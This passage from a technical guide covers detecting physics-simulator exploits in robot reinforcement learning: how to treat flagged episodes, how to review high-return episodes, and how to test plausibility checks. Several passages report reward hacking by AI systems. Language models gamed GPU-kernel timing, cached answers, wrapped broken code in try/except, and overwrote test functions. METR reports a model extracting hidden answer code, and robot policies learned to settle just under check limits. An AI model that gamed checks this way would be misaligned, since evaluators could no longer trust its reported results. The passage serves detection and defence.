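Discarding the episode is the better response to a fault like this, but it still removes data from the scenes where the fault occurs. RoboTwin's evaluation has a similar problem. It tests a policy only in scenes where its own scripted demonstration succeeds, so it skipped the 16 scenes on the can task in which the demonstration failed with an ejection. Zhou and colleagues found that 13 of those demonstrations succeeded once they slowed the depenetration, which means that a simulator error had excluded those 13 scenes from the benchmark.

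### Four scores for one policy

How an engineer treats flagged episodes also changes the measured success rate of a finished policy. Zhou and colleagues scored two robot-control models, LingBot-VA and HyVLA, in four ways on five RoboTwin tasks that involve baskets or stacked bowls.

| Treatment of flagged episodes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as recorded | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay them with slower depenetration around the artifact | 87.3% | 91.0% |
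| Drop them | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Run new episodes with slower depenetration throughout | 87.1% | 78.4% |

Which model leads depends on how flagged episodes are handled. HyVLA leads in the recorded results, but LingBot-VA leads when the flagged episodes are removed.

LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes. Of the 59 flagged episodes, 40 were failures and 19 were successes. Dropping the flagged episodes removes 40 of the policy's 44 failures and leaves 197 successes in 201 episodes, or 98.0%. Dropping them is fair only if, with plausible physics, they would have been about as easy as the rest. Without that assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from 75.8% (every flagged episode fails) to 98.5% (every one succeeds).

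For the replayed score, the researchers repeated each flagged episode with the same recorded actions but capped the ejected object's depenetration speed at 1 m/s, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it. With the cap, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures, which gives 227 successes in 260 episodes. As a control, they applied the same brief cap to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed. The weakness of this score is that the arm repeats its original motions even if the can ends up somewhere new.

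Keeping the depenetration cap on throughout lets the policy react, but it changes the physics of every contact. With the cap on, LingBot-VA's success rate was 87.1%, compared with a recorded 81.8% on the same seeds. But on one task, in which the robot places various objects in a basket, the rate fell from 90% to 50%, even though only 2 of the 20 original episodes had contained an artifact. A cap can therefore lower performance on tasks that worked before, and an engineer who adds one to a training environment should retest them.

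Dropping flagged episodes is also risky when many of the flags are false. On the RoboLab benchmark, where only about a quarter of the flags were real, dropping every flagged episode raised one model's success rate from 28.1% to 29.9%. Dropping only the real artifacts would have raised it to an estimated 28.5%, based on human review. Most of the apparent improvement came from deleting ordinary failures that the check had flagged by mistake.

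### Repairing the cause

Repairing the flaw behind an exploit lowers the return the exploit earns, so the repair's effect doesn't depend on the check's recall. If the exploit earns 0 instead of 10 after the repair, the policy moves towards the intended behaviour even with the check switched off, without any false alarms.

The repair in RoboTwin changed one constant in PhysX's collision code, and results from the repaired engine can be used to judge the four scores. LingBot-VA's success rate in the repaired engine was 98%. Dropping the flagged episodes had given almost exactly that rate, while the replayed score, which Zhou and colleagues prefer as their estimate, was about 11 points too low. Over 300 HyVLA episodes in each engine, the repair raised successes from 269 to 290 and cut episodes with an artifact from 40 to 1. It barely changed results on 39 other tasks, where LingBot-VA succeeded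 in 719 of 780 episodes with the repaired engine and 721 with the original.

The repaired engine also seems to predict real performance better. The researchers tested five models on a real two-armed robot for 30 trials each and compared the results with 100 simulated episodes per engine.

| Model | Original engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89% | 98% | 24 of 30 |
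| InternVLA-A1 | 86% | 98% | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82% | 95% | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90% | 94% | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60% | 71% | 10 of 30 |

The rank correlation with the real robot, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. Much of this rise depends on small differences, since neighbouring models in the top four are only one or two real successes apart. Using all 300 of HyVLA's episodes, in which it succeeded 96.7% of the time, would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87. That is still clearly better than with the original engine, but five models are too few to be sure.

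Finding the cause of a violation takes more work than setting a penalty. One method is to replay a flagged episode and change a single setting just before the violation. On the can task, reducing the distance at which shapes start to generate contacts turned 19 of 21 failures into successes. Capping the depenetration speed fixed 18, making the can ten times heavier fixed 14, and adding solver passes fixed 12. The first two results suggested that the contact itself was the cause. When the researchers instead changed a setting from the first step, failures that contained no artifact also became successes, so the result no longer identified the cause.

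The actions also have to stay fixed. When Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over one second before the artifact, with the physics unchanged, it succeeded in 10 of the 21 episodes that had originally failed. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, and a slightly different release was often enough to avoid the fault. An engineer who changed a setting and reran the policy could easily attribute those 10 successes to the setting.

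Once the engine is repaired, the test needs new episodes, because the corrected constant also affects ordinary contacts, such as the fingers' grip on the can. A replay of an old episode in the repaired engine therefore diverges from its recording long before it reaches the artifact.

A policy that has already learned the exploit may recover slowly after a repair. In the two-behaviour example, the size of each update is also proportional to q(1 − q), because a policy that nearly always makes the same choice produces few episodes of the alternative to learn from. At q = 0.99, this factor is about 25 times smaller than at q = 0.5. Restoring a copy of the policy saved before the exploit spread is usually quicker, and the stored check values show when it spread.

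Some faults can't be fixed, for instance because the engine's code is closed or the cause is still unknown. If the fault occurs regardless of what the policy does, it is reasonable to discard the episode for now. If the policy causes the violation, the program should replace the episode's return with a value somewhat below what episodes without violations currently receive. In both cases, the training dashboard should show the number of flags per batch, since a steady rise under a discard rule suggests that the policy is drifting towards an exploit.

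## Reviewing high-reward episodes, in simulators and in other environments

A check can flag only the kinds of violation that its author thought of, so someone also has to watch episodes that passed every check, ideally starting with those with the highest returns. A policy learns an exploit because it increases return, so episodes that contain one tend to rank near the top.

### Why the highest returns come first

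Suppose 100 of 100,000 episodes contain the same simulator error. Returns follow a normal distribution, except that the error shifts each affected episode's return by a fixed number of standard deviations. The table shows how many affected episodes a reviewer would find, on average, by watching 100 episodes.

| Effect of the error on the return | Found in the top 100 | Found in a random 100 |
|---|---|---|
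| Raises it by 3 standard deviations | 40 | 0.1 |
| Raises it by 2 | 13 | 0.1 |
| Raises it by 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowers it by 3 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the first row, watching the 100 episodes with the highest reward is 400 times as productive as watching 100 at random. The last row shows why a small random sample is also worth watching, since an error that only hurts the policy never appears among the highest-reward episodes.

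Training increases the concentration, because each update makes rewarded behaviour more common. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a case outside robotics, in which reinforcement learning trained a language model to write faster GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). The benchmark timed only the main queue of work on the processor, and the model learned to put work on other queues. Of 250 generated programs, 82 used this loophole, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. According to the paper, nobody can anticipate such exploits before training.

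Ranking episodes by raw return can mislead when some starting scenes are easier than others, because episodes from the easy scenes fill the top of the list. Ranking within each type of scene fixes this, as does ranking by how far the return exceeded what the training program predicted at the start of the episode. Once a policy uses an exploit in nearly every episode, the top-ranked episodes no longer differ from the rest, and the reviewer has to compare the policy with an older copy of itself.

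A high return is a reason to look at an episode but not to reject it, because a rule that discarded every surprisingly good episode would lose discoveries as well as exploits. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both. They recount the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

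### A review procedure

1. Select the episodes with the highest returns and those around sudden jumps in the learning curve.
2. Recover a full record of each one.
3. Watch it in slow motion beside the plots of each measure.
4. Have two people judge it independently, without knowing why it was selected.
5. Turn each new exploit into a check.

A simple way to select episodes for review is to save every one that sets a new record for the return. If the returns came from a fixed distribution, the expected number of records in n episodes would be about ln n + 0.58, which is about 14 for a million episodes. An improving policy sets many more. Requiring each new record to beat the old one by at least 5% keeps the number small, because at most about 94 records are then possible as the return climbs from 10 to 1,000.

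When the learning curve shows a jump in average return during training, the reviewer should run the policies saved just before and just after it in the same starting scenes and compare what they do. The jump may reflect a real new skill rather than an exploit, as when the hide-and-seek agents learned to build shelters. An exploit can also spread without a visible jump, so this comparison supplements the ranking but can't replace it.

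The return is known only when the episode ends, and by then a rolling buffer of the last 0.4 seconds has discarded most of the episode. If the simulator is deterministic, replaying the episode from its seed and recorded actuation recovers all of it. If it isn't, the engineer can run the same copy of the policy several times in the same scene with full logging. A learned exploit will usually recur within a few runs, while an accident usually won't.

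Rendering one frame per 4-millisecond physics step and playing the video at 30 frames per second slows the motion by a factor of about eight. A 20-second episode then takes nearly three minutes to watch, so it makes sense to watch at normal speed first and slow down only around peaks in the plots. The renderer should draw both the visible surfaces and the collision shapes, because the contact solver uses the collision shapes. The plots should include the reward at each step. A burst of reward just after a spike in penetration depth or energy is a strong reason to investigate that part of the episode.

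Raters should not know the return, the flags or the stage of training, and they should judge the motion before they see the plots, since a spike on a plot can persuade someone that they saw a glitch. When Zhou and colleagues reviewed the can task, they showed the clips in random order, and the engineers rated each clip alone before settling disagreements by discussion. The engineers judged whether any object moved implausibly and whether the robot had been acting sensibly for the task until then. The second question is very useful for finding exploits, because a policy often has to do something odd to set one up. The robot had been acting sensibly before 38 of the 40 detected events, as one would expect if the events were accidents.

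It is worth keeping the ratings from before the discussion, because they show how hard the judgement was. Raw agreement looks too good when implausible clips are rare. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 clips as implausible and have 5 of those in common. They agree on 90 clips, but two people who each marked 10 clips at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

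(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With a value this low, the raters probably need a clearer definition of implausible motion before they continue.

Two raters can also miss the same problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) applied a similar procedure to GPU kernels written by language models. After two corrections to the benchmark's method, 453 kernels still beat the standard version, and two language models independently read each kernel's code. The audit found only 4 genuine exploits. This is encouraging, but language models trained on similar data may well overlook the same tricks, so a person should read at least some of the kernels that both models passed.

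The rule for objects stuck to an open gripper came from a review like this. One of the researchers watched episodes that SimuGuard had not flagged and saw a remote control hanging from an open gripper, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a rule for this case. The rule catches the remote control, but this is no evidence that it works, since they used that episode to write it.

A new check should measure what went wrong physically, not just how the exploit looked. *Kevin* (2025), another project that trained a language model to write GPU kernels, shows that a rule targeting the form of an exploit can be too broad. The model sometimes wrapped a broken kernel in Python's try and except commands, so that the standard version ran when the kernel failed. The researchers then gave zero reward to any program that contained either word. This stops the trick, but it also penalises legitimate programs that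 use these commands to handle errors. For a robot, this would be like flagging every episode in which a foot slides because one exploit involved sliding. Testing for friction beyond the friction cone would catch that exploit without flagging ordinary slips.

### Telling a learned exploit from an accident

If the policy has learned to use a simulator error, flagged episodes should have higher rewards than unflagged ones. For finished policies, flagged episodes usually seem to have lower rewards.

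| Policy and benchmark | Flagged episodes that succeeded | Unflagged episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five RoboTwin container tasks | 32% (19 of 59) | 98% (197 of 201) |
| π0.5, RoboLab | 21.0% | 29.9% |
| GR00T N1.7, RoboLab | 5.6% | 9.2% |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because only about a quarter of the flags on RoboLab were real. Zhou and colleagues were evaluating these policies, so the runs did not reward ejections. A can that leaves a basket at several metres per second usually ends up in the wrong place, and the 40 failures reflect this.

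Ten of the 19 successes failed in the replay with slower depenetration, so some or all of them may have depended on the error. Training could reinforce episodes like these even though the error hurts performance on average, so the best flagged episodes are worth checking as well as the average.

Repeated runs help distinguish a learned exploit from an accident. LingBot-VA attempted the can task in three runs of 30 scenes each, and the episode list shows three scenes with an artifact in every run. In each of these scenes, LingBot-VA succeeded once and failed twice. A policy that had learned to exploit the artifact would have succeeded far more consistently.

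Comparing the returns of flagged and unflagged episodes can mislead when the robot earns reward at every step, because longer episodes have higher returns and more time to trigger a false alarm. Suppose half the episodes last 100 steps and half last 1,000, each step gives a reward of 1, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The average return is then 915 for flagged episodes and 530 for unflagged ones, although no exploit exists. Comparing episodes of similar length removes this effect. Difficult scenes can cause the reverse error, because they may produce more violations and lower returns, so the comparison should also stay within one type of scene.

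The other main test is to track the share of flagged episodes over training. Accidents should stay roughly constant or become rarer as the policy gets less clumsy, whereas a learned exploit becomes more common. In a batch of 4,096 episodes with a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms alone produce an average of 41 flags, with a standard deviation of about 6. A single batch with 60 flags can occur by chance among thousands of batches, but several in a row need an explanation. Counting flags separately for each check and pair of bodies reveals a new exploit sooner, because a rise from 1 to 15 flags for the left foot and the floor is easy to miss in the total.

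The spread can be very sudden. In the two-behaviour example from the last section, each update is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of episodes that use the exploit. A given update also changes q most when the policy is undecided, which contributes the same factor again, so

rate of growth of q ∝ q²(1 − q)².

Solving this equation shows that the exploit takes about eight times as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. (If the program rescales returns in each batch, the ratio is about two.) With 41 false alarms per batch, the exploit clearly raises the number of flags only when its share reaches about 0.5%. By then, roughly four-fifths of the time from 0.1% to 50% has passed. Reviewing the top returns can reveal the exploit much earlier, because a handful of very high-return episodes stand out there even when they would barely change the batch's total number of flags.

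The share of flagged episodes can rise without an exploit, because a policy that learns to move faster may trigger more false alarms. To check for an exploit, the engineer can repair the fault or slow the depenetration, then rerun the same copy of the policy in the same scenes. If the return falls back to where it was before the flags increased, the policy was relying on the error.

### GPU kernels that seem faster than the hardware

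Outside robotics, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed an anomaly detection task in 2022 in which a detector is given a trusted policy and must decide whether another policy is exploiting a flawed reward. This comparison can mislead because a policy with a new and legitimate strategy also behaves differently from the trusted one. Checking against a physical limit avoids this problem because it needs no example of normal behaviour.

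GPU kernels are the closest match in software, because the processor can perform only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use this to compute the shortest possible running time of a task:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

One of their tasks moves about 126 MB on a processor with a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum time for the task. If a kernel's reported time is shorter, the researchers look for cheating and check whether the bound itself is wrong.

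This limit is more informative than the speedup over an existing program. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between speedup and distance from the limit. A large speedup can be legitimate if the old program was slow, just as a high return can be legitimate if the policy has found a better gait.

Implausible speeds have exposed false results. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of more than 1,000-fold from a coding agent, a language model that writes and tests programs by itself. The test program reused the same inputs, so a kernel could compute the answer once, store it, and return the stored copy during the timed run. The kernel still passed the correctness test. If a kernel started at 0.12 milliseconds on the task with a hardware minimum of 0.06 milliseconds, a 1,000-fold speedup would reduce its time to 0.00012 milliseconds, 500 times faster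 than the hardware permits.

The hardware limit alone is not enough, because a kernel could return a stored answer and then wait long enough to report a believable time. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating, which they detected with tests during the run and a language model that read the code, not with the hardware limit. New exploits still appear occasionally, so a person reviews every kernel proposed as a new baseline. Each baseline is the fastest valid kernel for its task, so this amounts to reviewing the episodes with the highest returns.

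The limit also depends on assumptions, as does a joint-speed limit taken from a data sheet. A processor does arithmetic faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers, so a limit computed for 32 bits would flag a legitimate 16-bit kernel. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore guides the agents with a limit based on the slower 32-bit arithmetic but tests for cheating with a 16-bit limit. The limit in SOL-ExecBench depends only on the size of the data. If a matrix contained only zeros, a program could skip most of the work and legitimately beat that limit.

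### How three treatments of cheating change a score

In most software tasks, physics sets no upper limit on the score, and the treatment of flagged runs can matter even more than it did for the robot benchmarks. METR (2026), which tests AI models, measured the length of programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

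| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The first may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the longest informative tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Similarly, if most of the flagged robot episodes come from one task, dropping them can remove that task from the average, so the number of remaining episodes per task should appear beside the score.

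Developers who train language models to write code also choose between penalizing and discarding, because a model can learn to overwrite the function that tests its answers. At the same check accuracy, penalties tend to suppress this more reliably than discarding, but they reduce coding skill more when the check often flags legitimate answers. Discarding can fail slowly even with a perfect check, because the model may also overwrite the test function in answers that happen to be correct. Those answers stay in the training data and reinforce the habit. Similarly, a robot may learn a risky approach to a wall that only sometimes ends in penetration, so it is worth tracking how often the approach occurs as well as the violation.

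A penalty can also be too small if the honest alternative is usually failure. Suppose a correct answer earns 5, a wrong one earns 1, and the check catches 90% of cheating and reduces its reward to 1. Cheating then earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4,

which is less than a correct answer but more than a wrong one. On problems that the model can't yet solve, training will favour cheating. A robot that can't yet insert a peg is in the same position, so the penalty has to make an exploit worth less than an honest failure.

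### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Physical limits hold for any policy on any task. If a can gains 2.4 J that nothing supplied, the simulation is wrong, even if the designer never considered cans. Most software tasks have no such limit, so a reviewer has to decide what the task's author intended. For example, storing a result and reusing it is good practice in ordinary programming but defeats the purpose of a speed test. METR's definition of cheating also depends on what each task allows, and METR notes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

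Reviewers of robot training episodes have to make the same judgement when a motion is physically possible but unwanted. Two careful raters could disagree about whether the humanoid that slid on its hips had done its task. A review form should therefore have separate questions for whether the motion was possible and whether it was what the designer wanted. A new plausibility check is needed only if the motion was impossible.

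## Testing the checks and finding what they miss

A plausibility check can have bugs that go unnoticed for a long time. Isaac Lab's torque-limit function is meant to report a violation when a motor applies less torque than its controller computed. According to Isaac Lab's changelog, until version 0.45.3 (August 2025) the function reported a violation when the two torques were equal and none when they differed.

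One test episode could easily have missed this error. The function flags an episode if any joint meets its condition. If an engineer tests it by overloading one of a robot's twelve joints, the faulty version raises an alarm, as it should, but only because the other eleven are working normally. An episode in which every motor stays within its limit reveals the error, because the faulty version flags that one too. Each check therefore needs at least two test episodes, one that must trigger it and one that must not. The second should be a legitimate motion that resembles the violation as closely as possible.

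| Check | Must raise a flag | Must not raise a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | A finger 3 mm inside a cup for 2 seconds | A landing at 3 m/s |
| Energy residual | 1 m/s added to the robot's velocity and left out of the log | A jump from a standing start |
| Momentum in flight | A 30-newton push that never ends | A backflip |
| Crossing a wall | A fingertip moved through the wall between two steps | The same fingertip moved through a doorway |
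| Invalid values | NaN written into one joint speed | An ordinary reset |

Rerunning these tests after every software update is worthwhile, because the data a check reads can change even if the check's code doesn't. In November 2025, an Isaac Lab update lowered the threshold for reporting a contact from 1.0 to 0, because a setting had raised it by mistake. If the unit is newtons, a 10 g can resting on a table would have produced no contact report before the change, since it presses down with only about 0.1 newtons. An update in June 2026 fixed contact sensors that could return data from before a reset. Two others, in August and November 2025, corrected the counts of episodes ended by each condition, so a dashboard can show wrong totals even when the individual flags are correct.

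### Breaking the simulator on purpose

In fault injection, an engineer breaks the simulator in a known way and sees which checks detect the fault. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael did this with two simple simulated systems, Acrobot and Reacher. Their checks are equations that hold in a correct simulator. In some, an expression is zero in every state, such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 for a joint angle θ. In others, a quantity stays constant over time, such as the energy of an undriven, frictionless robot.

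They drew up a list of 15 faults in advance, so that each fault had a known equation it should break:

- seven wrong constants, such as a link with a mass of 1.3 where the specification says 1.0
- two missing force terms, such as the Coriolis term, which arises when a joint moves on a link that is itself rotating
- two time steps too long for accurate results
- four scrambled observations, such as the sine of one angle swapped with the cosine of another

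The screening compared each equation's error in the broken simulator with that error's normal variation in a correct one. Without observation noise, it detected all 15 faults, identified the right equation every time, and raised no alarm on two fault-free simulators. With noise of 0.001, it detected and located 12. A simpler test, which starts both simulators from identical states and compares their observations, detected all 15 at both noise levels but couldn't identify which equation had failed.

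Measuring each equation's error separately made it possible to locate faults. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave the same separate errors to a standard statistical test, it located 14 of the 15 faults. This is a good reason to keep separate flags for overlap, energy and momentum in robot simulations. A combined score might detect the same faults, but an engineer would then have to work out what had gone wrong.

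The program can also identify which constant is wrong. It recovers the faulty system's equation from its trajectories, then checks whether changing a single constant explains it. It identified the right constant for all seven faults of this type, with a relative error of about one in ten million. If no single constant explains the equation, the program reports that instead of giving the best fit. This method is very sensitive to noise, and at a noise level of 0.001 it succeeded for only two of the seven faults. It therefore suits simulator logs much better than sensor data from a real robot.

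The simulator's own errors can hide injected faults. At Acrobot's standard step of 0.2 seconds, energy drifts so much that the screening located no error in a link's mass or length, even at 30%. With a step of 0.05 seconds, it located errors of 0.1%. Chaotic systems cause a different problem because tiny differences grow rapidly. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared software releases on a double pendulum balanced on a cart. After one step, the releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, but the difference grew tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate, it reaches 0.045 after about 460 steps and looks like a change in the physics, so such comparisons should use the first step.

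Their method does not cover robots with many contacts, so an engineer who trains a walking robot needs a separate list of faults. It helps to predict on paper how the check should respond to each fault before testing it. Suppose a robot should weigh 30 kg but the simulator gives it 39 kg. If the energy check uses the simulator's masses, it finds nothing, because the simulation is correct for a heavier robot. If it uses the specified masses, the result depends on the motion. When the robot slowly crouches by 10 cm, its motors absorb 38.3 J, but the check calculates that the robot loses only 29.4 J, leaving a residual of +8.8 J. When the robot stands back up, the residual is −8.8 J, which a check that flags only energy gains would miss. Testing only the standing motion would therefore wrongly suggest that the check can't detect extra mass.

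Scrambled observations should trigger none of the checks that read the simulator's true state, since the motion is still correct. Detecting the scrambling requires a check on the observations themselves.

The training curve is a poor substitute for these tests because an error in the physics may not slow learning. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained Acrobot policies with an extra reward based on a model's energy. When the model's mass was wrong by 10%, 30% or 100%, the policies learned about as fast as with the correct mass.

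### Estimating how much a check misses

Injected faults cover only violations that somebody thought of, so a person also has to watch real episodes that the check passed to estimate its recall on real episodes. Zhou and colleagues did this for SimuGuard on two benchmarks. On RoboLab, they picked 50 random tasks for each of two policies and one random unflagged episode per task. On RoboDojo, they picked 100 random unflagged episodes. One of the researchers watched all 200 and found one missed artifact, on RoboLab.

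One miss in 200 does not mean a recall of 99.5%. Recall compares the missed artifacts with the ones the check found:

recall = real artifacts flagged / (real artifacts flagged + artifacts missed).

Because most episodes are unflagged, even a low miss rate can add up to many missed artifacts.

| | RoboLab | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged episodes with a real artifact, estimated | 199 | 125 |
| Unflagged episodes | 4,036 | 2,464 |
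| Missed in the 100 watched | 1 | 0 |
| Missed in total, estimated | 40 | 0 |
| Missed in total, 95% upper bound | 188 | 71 |
| Recall, estimated | 83% | 100% |
| Recall, lower bound | 51% | 64% |

The bounds treat the number of real artifacts among the flags as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. SimuGuard may therefore catch anywhere from half to nearly all of the artifacts on RoboLab.

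Zhou and colleagues weight the two policies separately and estimate the recall on RoboLab at 84%. They also set three simple rules to flag the same number of episodes. A limit on top speed had a recall of 65%, a limit on sudden changes in velocity 62%, and a limit on penetration depth 34%. All four figures depend on the same single miss, so the comparison between rules is probably more reliable than the figures.

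SimuGuard missed the remote control that hung from an open gripper. Lowering the thresholds would have been the wrong response, because SimuGuard looks for sudden motion.

Reviewers also miss violations. An engineer can estimate how often by mixing clips with known violations into the sample. If the reviewer catches 8 of the 10 planted clips, the engineer should count the violations in the real clips that the reviewer caught and the checks missed, then divide by 0.8 to estimate how many the checks missed in total.

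Replaying episodes in a repaired simulator is another way to look for artifacts the checks missed. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 LingBot-VA episodes from the five container tasks in the repaired version of PhysX. Three of the four unflagged failures became successes, so missed artifacts caused at most three of those failures. The replays provide little evidence about missed artifacts that caused a success, which matter more in training. Of the 197 unflagged successes, 27 failed in the replay, but the repair also changes how the fingers grip, and that alone can make a replay fail.

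Random sampling becomes impractical when exploits are rare. If 100 of 100,000 training episodes contain an exploit and the check misses 10 of them, a reviewer has to watch about 10,000 unflagged episodes to find one. It makes sense to sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among episodes with high returns or with values just under a limit. The estimate then has to weight each group by its size:

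missed artifacts = Σ (episodes in the group × share missed in the group's sample).

Suppose 400 of 4,000 unflagged episodes lie close to a limit. If a reviewer checks 100 of those and finds 5 missed artifacts, then checks 100 of the other 3,600 and finds none, the estimated total is 20 missed artifacts. Pooling the two samples would give an estimate of 100.

### When the policy trains against the check

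A recall estimate applies only to the policies that produced the episodes used to measure it. Once a flag lowers the return, training favours behaviour the check doesn't flag, so recall can fall even if the check stays the same. The policy may also settle just under the limit. Suppose a simulated finger holds a cup more securely the deeper it sinks in, and the check flags any overlap over 1 mm. The policy gets the highest return with an overlap of about 0.95 mm, and every episode passes.

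A histogram can reveal this. The engineer divides each episode's greatest overlap by its limit, then counts the episodes between 0.8 and 0.9 and those between 0.9 and 1. In legitimate motion, large values are usually rarer than small ones, so at most about half of these episodes should fall in the upper range. If 70 of 90 do, that is more than five standard deviations above the 45 expected from an even split. Discarding the flagged episodes doesn't cause this excess, because it removes only values above 1.

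Some pile-ups are harmless. For example, a robot that runs as fast as its motors allow will often have joint speeds just under the limit. The peak can also lie well below 1, because a policy that acts partly at random needs a margin to avoid accidental flags. If the cause is unclear, the engineer can continue training a copy of the policy with the limit lowered by 20%. If the peak moves down with the limit, the policy is adapting to the check.

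The other test uses a measure that is kept out of training. For example, the training program can penalise the overlap in the engine's contact report while the engineer tracks the overlap computed from meshes. If the reported overlap falls during training and the mesh overlap rises, the policy has probably found contacts that the engine doesn't report. The held-out measure loses its value if the engineer uses it to choose between many policies, because that choice is also optimisation. It should also differ enough from the training measure to catch errors that the training measure misses. A stricter limit on the same contact report, for example, would miss the same contacts.

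### Episodes that pass every check and are still wrong

A physically impossible motion can pass every check if the robot's model file overstates the torque its motors can supply. For example, if the file gives a joint 60 newton-metres but the real motor supplies only 30, a check that reads its limit from the same file won't flag torques between 30 and 60.

Even checking torque against the peak limit on the data sheet can miss overheating. A motor that can supply 30 newton-metres for a few seconds might sustain only 12. If a policy applies 25 newton-metres half the time and nothing otherwise, its root-mean-square torque, a rough measure of heating, is √(½ × 25²) = 17.7 newton-metres. That is more than the motor can sustain, so the real motor would overheat without exceeding its peak limit. The check should also compare the root-mean-square torque over several seconds or minutes with the continuous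 rating.

A simulated motor that responds instantly can also let a policy keep its balance with corrections that would come too late on the real robot. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fitted a simple motor model to torques recorded from a simulated ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and used a delay of 20 milliseconds. One test is to rerun the finished policy with slower and weaker motors. If a modest change makes the robot fall, the policy was relying on the motor model.

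A robot can also collect reward by doing almost nothing. Singh trained policies in nine versions of a simulator and tested them in MuJoCo. The policies from the two most damaged versions stood still and ignored their commands, but they never fell. Their returns of 9.9 and 9.7 ranked third and fourth of the nine, behind 16.8 and 15.2. No plausibility check would flag these policies, because a robot standing still gains no energy and exceeds no speed limit.

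Singh then added a score for following the commanded speed and turning rate. At each step it is

exp(−(speed error² + turning error²) / 0.25),

and it is zero after a fall. When the command is 1 m/s straight ahead, a robot that stands still scores 0.02 and one that is off by 0.1 m/s scores 0.96. Over all the test commands, standing still averaged 0.069, and a policy that the simulator's developers had released averaged 0.942. For other tasks, an engineer can run a policy that holds the starting pose and record its return. A trained policy that barely beats this baseline needs a closer look, whatever its plausibility flags say.

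### Learned simulators

Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator. It is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. Each prediction consists of 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of 12 joints. These don't include contact forces or height, so a check can't compute overlap or potential energy.

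A check can still test whether the predicted numbers are consistent with each other. Singh's kinematic residual measures whether the joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. It ranked 97 simulators in nearly the same order as their prediction error after 100 steps (2 seconds), with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.83 when a policy supplied the commands instead of a recording.

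The same idea failed as an alarm during a run. A score based on such inconsistencies had an AUROC of 0.54 for identifying the moments when the prediction had become useless. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Singh points out that a learned simulator can predict a state that is wrong but perfectly self-consistent, such as a robot walking steadily when the real one would have tripped.

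Correcting the inconsistency can make the prediction worse. Forcing the joint angles to follow the joint speeds made the error after 368 steps 2.3 times as large, because the relation between them is only approximate at 50 predictions per second. Rescaling the gravity direction vector to length 1, which it should always have, reduced the error by 3.5%.

Policies can exploit a learned simulator just as they exploit a contact solver. Singh rebuilt the network and trained it on about 8,000 recorded steps in which the robot never fell. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall. Policies trained in three of them earned higher imagined returns than a policy trained in the released simulator, but in MuJoCo they fell in every episode. The states they visited were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those visited by the developers' policy, compared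 with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. Distance from the training data is therefore worth logging, although there are too few policies here to set a limit.

Developers often use several networks and lower the reward when their predictions disagree. In the released simulator, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. In one simulator that Singh trained on 6 million states, the disagreement penalty also outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately. The average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1 over 2,000 updates.

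The most promising check was to run a trusted policy inside the simulator and see whether it still walked. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator on new data. All 18 predicted more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Ranking the copies by how well the developers' policy followed commands inside them was far more accurate than ranking them by their error eight steps ahead. This was a secondary result from one robot on flat ground, with no real hardware, and the study's main comparisons were inconclusive.

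It is safer to run the finished policy in an ordinary physics engine as well, where contact and energy checks work. Singh's MuJoCo tests exposed falls that the learned simulators had not predicted.

### Checking generated video

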